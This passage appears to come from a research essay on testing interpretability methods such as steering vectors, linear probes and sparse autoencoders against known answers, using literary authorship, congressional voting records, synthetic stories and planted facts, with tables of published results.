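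They also generated artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely v matched that direction. This known-answer test was easy because the true direction was the only systematic difference between the two groups. A confound such as carpentry would also raise the ratio, so a high ratio is a reason to expect that a vector will have some effect, though not necessarily the one its name suggests.

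Successful steering doesn't single out one correct direction either. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall.

### Steering towards a style

Most steering studies use another model to judge the output. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked 190 people to rate texts that a version of Llama 3 wrote while being steered towards one of six emotions. On a scale from 0 to 7, perceived disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, and fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. Joy, sadness and anger increased less, and surprise did not increase. The texts stayed about as easy to understand as unsteered ones up to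 a strength of about 0.15, less than half the maximum, and then became harder to follow.

The readers also noticed side effects, perceiving more disgust and sadness when the researchers steered towards anger. An automatic emotion classifier detected few of these overlaps, although it tended to label the angry texts as disgusted. Ordinary readers are good at judging whether a text sounds disgusted, but few could recognise Gaskell's style.

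The steering study closest to a test on settled authorship concerns literary translators. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used seven books, including *Pinocchio* and *Crime and Punishment*, each in two professional English translations. Both translations of a book have the same plot and characters, which controls for subject better than comparing any two novelists would. For each book, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish between the two translators and a machine translation. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 77% to 99%.

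They then tried to make language models translate in one translator's style, using 20 sample paragraphs. The table shows the average probabilities the classifiers assigned to the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and an automatic score for translation quality.

| Method | Probability of either human translator | Probability of the intended translator | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to translate | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
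| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Difference-of-means steering | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Trained intervention on activations | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

Some of the improvement came from sounding less like a machine. If that were the only effect, the probability assigned to the two human translators would be split equally between them. With difference-of-means steering, the intended translator received about three-quarters of it, so the vector carried something specific to that person. The result was less clear for sparse-autoencoder steering in Llama 3.1 8B, where the intended translator received 0.31 out of 0.59, just over half.

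The classifiers are the main weakness. They were trained on other paragraphs of the same books, so they could be detecting details such as how a translator spells a Russian name, and a steering vector could learn to produce those details. Scalena and colleagues also found that, for some languages, very strong steering made the classifiers nearly 100% confident that a human translator had produced the text, although it was mostly nonsense. A high classifier score alone therefore does not show that steering has reproduced a style.

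### A steering test on a settled distinction

The findings of textual scholarship cover only real texts, so they can't be used directly to check what a steered model generates. Scholars know that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, but she didn't write any page the model generates, even when it is steered toward her style. A researcher can instead measure how steering changes the probabilities the model assigns to real pages, as An and colleagues did for historical periods.

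In an invented example, a researcher builds a vector from some novels by Eliot and Gaskell and holds out the rest. The model's average log-probability per token is −3.00 on the held-out pages of both novelists. Steering the model towards Eliot with the vector changes this to −2.95 on Eliot's pages and −3.10 on Gaskell's, a difference of 0.15 in Eliot's favour. A vector that only made Victorian prose more likely would have raised both figures about equally.

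The researcher should repeat the measurement with control directions, adjusting the strength of each until it disturbs the model's predictions on neutral text as much as the real vector does. Random directions show the effect of any push of that size, which can be substantial. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steering towards "unknown" raised the rate at which the three models declined to answer questions on which their wrong answers were unstable by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

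Matched controls are more demanding. A vector for the difference between one half of Eliot's novels and the other captures differences in names, settings and editions, but not in author. A vector for another pair of Victorian novelists would show whether the effect is specific to Eliot and Gaskell. If the real vector has a larger effect than all 99 such controls, the p-value is 0.01. The test also needs a positive control, such as putting a few pages of Eliot in the prompt, to confirm that the measurement can detect a shift towards Eliot.

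Even on real pages, a vector could succeed by making a few favourite words more likely. The researcher should therefore leave names out of the calculation and score function words separately from the rest. For generated text, the researcher has to measure success with features other than those that defined the vector. If a vector built from *The Federalist* makes a model write "upon" in every other sentence, a classifier based on function words will attribute the result to Hamilton. A classifier that ignores the words that best separated the essays used to build the vector would be less prone to this error. Stropkay and colleagues' method could supply one by training a separate model on each author's work with those words masked.

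The output must also remain readable. Low disturbance on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee this, so the researcher should check the generated text for repetition and have people read a sample without knowing which vector produced it. The unsteered model's output should be checked the same way. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran Llama-3.1-8B with the software they used for ablation, it fell into repetitive loops in 13% of cases both with and without the intervention, compared with under 1% with their ordinary software.

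Romain Gary's novels would allow a harder version of the test. A researcher could build a vector from the difference between the books Gary published under that name and those of other French novelists of the period, then apply it to pages he published as Émile Ajar. If steering towards Gary raised the probability of Ajar's pages more than that of pages by novelists left out of the vector, the vector would have captured something that Gary's change of style did not remove. Here too, the model's training data should stop before the confession.

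## Other ways to check a direction

To get known answers for testing a direction, researchers usually have a model write labelled text, train a known fact into a model, or borrow a measurement from another field, rather than use literary history. These methods supply far more examples than a novelist's seven books, but each has its own confounds.

### Text written to order

Wu and colleagues built AxBench from 500 concepts taken from machine-written labels for sparse-autoencoder features. To get texts containing each concept, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answer ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. They used 144 labelled texts per concept for training and about 72 for testing. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense. If the concept were riverbanks, such a text might discuss financial banks.

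The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

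The detection figure, known as AUC, is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these grades, which a single low grade pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 0.5 average 1.5 but have a harmonic mean of 1.

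Word counts came within 0.03 of the best direction's detection score, so a good one here is little evidence that a direction captures more than vocabulary. Good detection didn't guarantee good steering either. Choosing autoencoder features with the labelled texts raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly.

The labels are fairly certain because Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini what to write about. But authorship is a confound, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts that contain the concept and the Gemma model under test wrote those that don't. A direction built from these texts may respond partly to GPT-4o-mini's style. The Llama probe that distinguished GPT-4o's novels from GPT-4.1's shows that activations can reveal which model wrote a text. The riverbank-style texts reduce this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too, but Gemma wrote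 the other negative texts in the test.

This confound may exaggerate the weakness of sparse autoencoders, since a feature chosen by its label was not trained to tell the two writers apart. Still, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found little advantage in them. They collected 113 labelled datasets, including one of headlines that did or didn't run on a front page. For each dataset, they picked whichever of five standard kinds of probe did best on validation data. When they added probes on autoencoder features to the options, they picked one of these for 14 datasets, and average performance on the test data fell slightly.

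*From Stories to Features* removes the difference between writers by having a single model write both stories in each pair. Both start from the same situation, but one shows a concept and the other its opposite. One pair contrasts working honestly towards a goal with reward hacking, which means exploiting a scoring system without solving the problem. The collection has 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, in five languages and ten genres, and cost about $500. Directions built from stories written by one model separated the two sides of a contrast in stories written by another, with a median AUC of at least 0.993.

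The researchers then looked for the same concepts in 128,000 samples of chat conversations and 128,000 of web text. They took the samples with the most extreme scores on each direction and used another language model to judge whether the marked passages clearly expressed the concept. Every contrast had at least one confirmed example in each of three model families, and about nine in ten had at least 64.

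This is better evidence than success on more synthetic stories, but the search covered only the highest and lowest scores, so it can't show how many examples a direction missed. Researchers also need to compare the counts with those from random passages, because a quality as common as formality would turn up in almost any sample. A test on held-out novels can show how many examples the direction missed, because the researcher knows who wrote every page.

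The results from the stories also suggest how many texts a stable direction needs. With eight stories on each side, directions sorted new stories fairly well, with median AUCs between 0.81 and 0.93, but two directions built from different sets of eight had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose above 0.9. A direction built from three or four novels by each author could be similarly unstable, even if it classified well and the novels supplied many passages.

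The collection includes contrasts between honesty and deception, but the deceivers are characters in stories. A model can represent a character's lie without deceiving anyone itself, so the collection may not be more relevant to AI safety than the material in a literary archive, though it appears to be.

### Facts planted in a model

Researchers can also train a model on a subject of their choice and check whether a method can detect it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats.

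The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two versions' activations to get a direction for what the extra training had changed. When they added such a direction to a cake model's activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

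They then gave GPT-5 these steered answers and a list of words that each direction promoted, and let it send five prompts to the models. GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models. Without this information, it managed 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The researchers' own explanation makes this success less impressive. All of a model's training documents shared a subject, so the model could improve its predictions by encoding that subject no matter what it was reading. Removing this constant component worsened predictions on the training documents and, in two of three models, improved predictions on ordinary text. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

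A researcher could plant authorship in the same way, by training a model further on only George Eliot's writing. A method that detected Eliot in that model might still fail on a model trained on her novels among millions of other documents. The researcher would also know what the training text contained but not how the model stored it.

In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) came closer to planting a direction itself. They added small components to Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Each component measures activations along one direction and adds a second direction in response. They trained each one so that a trigger, such as the word "Norway", made the model produce a particular list of words. The direction the component measures should therefore represent the trigger.

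To interpret these directions, the researchers used a model they had trained to write texts with activations close to a given direction. For 32 components with ordinary words as triggers, 69% of the model's texts named the trigger. For 16 components with three-digit codes as triggers, none did. The 69% is somewhat generous, because a direction can point either way and the researchers counted only the way that worked better. Counting both ways gives 35%. The failure on codes would have been hard to notice without planted answers.

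We can be completely certain of the right directions only if the activations are artificial too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test with 128 invented features. One common kind of sparse autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody knows the right setting for a real model.

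### Voting records and political language

DW-NOMINATE, a measure of ideology from political science, uses votes in the US Congress to place each politician on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). It is the closest parallel to an author known from a contract, because both labels come from records outside the text.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three open models to write a statement in the voice of each of 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the activations of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and trained a linear probe on each head to predict the politicians' voting scores. For politicians left out of training, the probe on the best head in each model produced a ranking that correlated at about 0.85 with the ranking by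 actual voting scores.

Much of this could come from party alone. The two parties were about equal in size, and their scores hardly overlapped. Under those conditions, about three-quarters of the variation in the ranks lies between the parties, so a probe that put everyone in the right party but ordered them at random within it would reach a correlation of about 0.75. Let r be the correlation within each party. The overall correlation is then

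0.75 + 0.25 × r

An overall figure of 0.85 implies that r is about 0.4, so the probes seem to have learned something about differences within each party, but much less than the overall figure suggests.

A more serious limitation is that the prompts contained the politicians' names but nothing they had written. This is like testing an authorship direction on the words "George Eliot" instead of a page of *Middlemarch*. Because the models might have memorised the politicians' voting scores, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes to prompts naming 400 news outlets. The probes' rankings correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings by politically balanced panels. Memorised scores couldn't explain this, so the probes evidently respond to a broader left–right scale. But a model can associate Fox News with conservatism without being able to detect conservatism in an unfamiliar text.

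Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, did use the politicians' own words, from 190,491 party-labelled tweets by members of Congress. A linear probe at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 on held-out tweets. The difference of means reached only 0.715.

Tam takes this gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the probe also uses a single direction. The gap could have the same cause as in the earlier two-entry example, where a probe beat the difference of means because it gave less weight to the entry that varied more within each group.

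The topics of the tweets may explain much of the result. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features. One of the most Republican features responded to tweets about the tax authority, immigration enforcement and energy policy, and one of the most Democratic responded to tweets about voting rights. Tam reports no word-count baseline and no test on held-out topics or politicians. The same politician's tweets could therefore appear in both training and testing, and the effective sample size is closer to the number of politicians than to the 190,491 tweets.

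A direction for partisanship should separate two politicians who disagree about the same bill, even if a party's choice of topics is arguably part of its politics, much as "upon" is part of Hamilton's style. Tweets matched by bill would test this. Another test could use the tweets' dates, which run from 2016 to 2023. In the later years, Republicans were often attacking Joe Biden's administration. A probe trained only on those years might have learned to recognise attacks on the government, in which case it would label many Democratic tweets from Donald Trump's first term as Republican.

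In a follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam applied the direction to 84 unfinished sentences, such as "The Vietnam War was". The chat version of Llama completed them all in a balanced way. Yet the sentences scored 0.169 on average, further towards the Republican end than the average Republican tweet (0.080). About two-thirds of the 0.169 came from a constant shared by all the sentences. So a cut-off that works on tweets can be badly wrong for other kinds of text, and one learned from Eliot's and Gaskell's novels could fail in the same way on their letters.

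Steering also gave mixed results. Pushing the model right made it call a public health-insurance plan "a nightmare for taxpayers". But on a prompt about adding justices to the Supreme Court, pushing it left produced an invented quotation in which Barack Obama opposed the idea, and pushing it right produced an argument that a larger court would be constitutional. Tam doesn't measure how often steering worked as intended.

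A stronger test would combine the two designs. The model would read politicians' speeches, which the researcher would label with voting scores. The researcher would hold out all speeches by some politicians, and compare members of the same party speaking about the same bill. Voting scores contain no information about how partisans talk, which is an advantage in an answer key, although it led Tam to prefer tweets labelled by party.

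### A model that has read no criticism

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 37 novels by ten women, including six by Austen, eight by Gaskell and two by Eliot. The training data contained no criticism of the novels, so the model couldn't have memorised the critics' views.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's eight layers. To interpret the features, they wrote 665 short prompts and labelled them with eleven concepts, such as marriage, wealth, love and duty. They then matched each selective feature with the concept whose prompts it picked out best, and often with a second concept. The clearest feature, for "male", scored 0.74 on a measure that reaches 1 when a feature ranks every prompt with the concept above every prompt without it. Features in the later layers averaged only about 0.22.

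Gender, family and marriage often shared features. In the last layer, marriage had strong links to wealth and society but only a weak one to love. Mahran and Simbeck point out that this fits familiar readings of the novels, in which marriage is often an economic arrangement. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, one character defends accepting a proposal for financial security.

However, some of these links may come from the prompts. The phrase "His wife" is labeled for marriage, male and female, so a feature that responds to it will tend to connect marriage with gender whether or not the two are connected in the novels. Researchers could check this by comparing the links between features with the overlap between the labels, or by repeating the analysis on a model trained on different books.

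The match with literary criticism is also too flexible to count as a known-answer test. Mahran and Simbeck found the links first and then cited novels and critics that agreed with them. If they had found a strong link between marriage and love, they could have cited *Persuasion*, whose heroine marries the man she has loved for eight years. In a stricter test, critics would list the links they expect before anyone looks at the features, and researchers would then count how many appear.

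Like the models that Stropkay and colleagues trained on single authors, this one would be more useful for testing authorship. Its training text included all of Gaskell's novels but not *Adam Bede* or *Silas Marner*. A second model, trained without half of each author's works, would leave unseen novels by both authors for testing. The drawback is again the model's small size. It writes plausible nineteenth-century sentences, but its text soon becomes incoherent.

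### Shuffled labels, untrained networks and guessing games

Shuffling the labels is a check that needs no outside source of truth. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the voting scores among the politicians, the correlation was still around 0.15, about what chance would produce for the best of the 1,024 heads in a model. A chance correlation, averaged over two halves of 276 politicians each, has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the highest of 1,024 independent values should be a little over three standard deviations above zero, or about 0.14. A researcher who tries many layers and reports the best one should therefore repeat the whole search with shuffled labels.

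Kim and colleagues also replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls several times between the liberal and conservative ends of the scale and corresponds to no political idea. The best heads still predicted it with a correlation of about 0.5. Evidently, probes can recover a meaningless label fairly well if it is related to something the model represents. This is a tougher control than shuffling, which breaks every such relationship.

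Another control applies the same method to a network with random weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Heap and colleagues found that, in several settings, sparse autoencoders on randomised models received average interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders on trained models. This can happen because a random network still turns "carpenter" and "lace" into different lists of numbers, so a feature can respond to one word and not the other even though the network has learned nothing about language.

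An authorship study should run the probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe does equally well there, its success doesn't depend on anything the model learned, and it is probably relying on the words themselves. If it does better on the trained model, training has made the authors easier to separate, but the reason could still be subject matter or the model having memorized the books.

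Another check is to have a reader guess what a direction stands for. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built directions for 334 AxBench concepts and had their text-writing model produce eight texts for each. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the texts and chose the concept from a list of ten, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. It was right for 95.8% of the directions. Its score fell to 61.4% when it read passages found by searching ten million tokens of web text instead, and to 19.5% when it read texts from Qwen without the special training.

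This test can show that a direction has a recognisable meaning, but how precisely it identifies that meaning depends on the other nine options. A direction for warmth is easy to tell from one for tax law and much harder to tell from one for empathy. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore reserve their highest grade of evidence for descriptions that distinguish a feature from similar ones.

The guessing test is also poor at exposing confounds. If an Eliot direction actually responded to carpentry, the texts written for it might be full of workshops and men called Adam. A reader choosing from a list of ten novelists would recognise *Adam Bede* and answer "George Eliot", and the direction would pass because of the confound.

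### What scholarly labels add

Scholarly labels are attractive mainly because they are independent of the methods being tested. Archivists and historians established who wrote *Middlemarch* before language models existed, so nobody could have adjusted the answer to suit a method. Scholars may have strong views about their own disputes, but they have no stake in whether difference of means works. In AxBench, by contrast, a language model supplies both the concept's description and its examples.

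Even with independent labels, a researcher can bias the test by choosing which results to report. Someone who tried fifty pairs of novelists and reported only the three that worked could make almost any method look good. The researcher should choose the pairs and publish the choice before computing any directions.

The texts are also natural. Eliot wrote for readers, not to display a concept, so a page may show her habits strongly, weakly or not at all. Synthetic examples tend to be more blatant, like the thees and thous in the models' imitations of nineteenth-century dialogue. A method that works only on blatant examples may fail when researchers use it to monitor ordinary text.

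However, a direction for any one pair of novelists has to be based on only a handful of independent books. By comparison, *From Stories to Features* has 1,000 stories for each side of a contrast, and Congress has more than 500 politicians.

Names and subjects are also harder to control in existing texts than in generated stories. In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025), a classifier's strongest clues for Austen included "Knightley", "Bennet" and "Crawford", all surnames of her characters. Researchers who generate stories can use the same names and setting on both sides of a comparison, and they avoid memorisation because the stories are new.

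Authorship is less closely related to deception than a story about a liar or a model trained to hide a secret word, although neither of those involves a model that deceives for a purpose of its own. If the aim is to test the method rather than to find a deception direction, whether the test could expose a mistake matters more than how closely it resembles deception. Scholarly labels are good at exposing one kind of mistake, where a direction follows a book's names or subject instead of the property researchers named it after.

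The table compares the main kinds of evidence.

| Check | Source of the truth | Certainty | Material | Main remaining problems | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly labels | Archives and specialists | Very high in the best cases | Natural texts | Few works; names, subjects, memorisation | Hicke and Mimno's models were about 6.5 times as accurate as guessing on withheld novels |
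| Text written to order | A language model following instructions | Fairly high | Synthetic | The generator's style and its idea of the concept | Wu and colleagues: AUC of 0.942 for difference of means, 0.914 for word counts |
| Synthetic directions applied to real text | A language model's judgment | Moderate | Natural | Missed examples go uncounted | *From Stories to Features*: confirmed examples for all 1,036 contrasts |
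| Planted facts | The researchers who train the model | Very high about the training, lower about the activations | Artificially altered models | Unusually strong traces | Minder and colleagues: broad subject identified for 91% of models |
| Voting scores | Congressional records | High | Prompts containing names | Party, memorised reputations | Kim and colleagues: rank correlation of about 0.85 |
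| Party labels on tweets | Public record | Very high | Natural texts | Topic, repeated authors | Tam: AUC of 0.945 |
| Restricted training data | Literary critics | Moderate, and open to interpretation | Novels, tested with short prompts | Overlapping labels, matches chosen afterwards | Mahran and Simbeck: marriage linked more to wealth than to love |
| Shuffled labels and untrained networks | None needed | – | Same as the main test | Confounds in the text | Kim and colleagues: correlation of about 0.15 after shuffling |
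| Guessing the concept | The data used to build the direction | Fairly high | Generated text | Easy alternatives, shared confounds | De Schamphelaere and colleagues: 95.8% correct from ten options |
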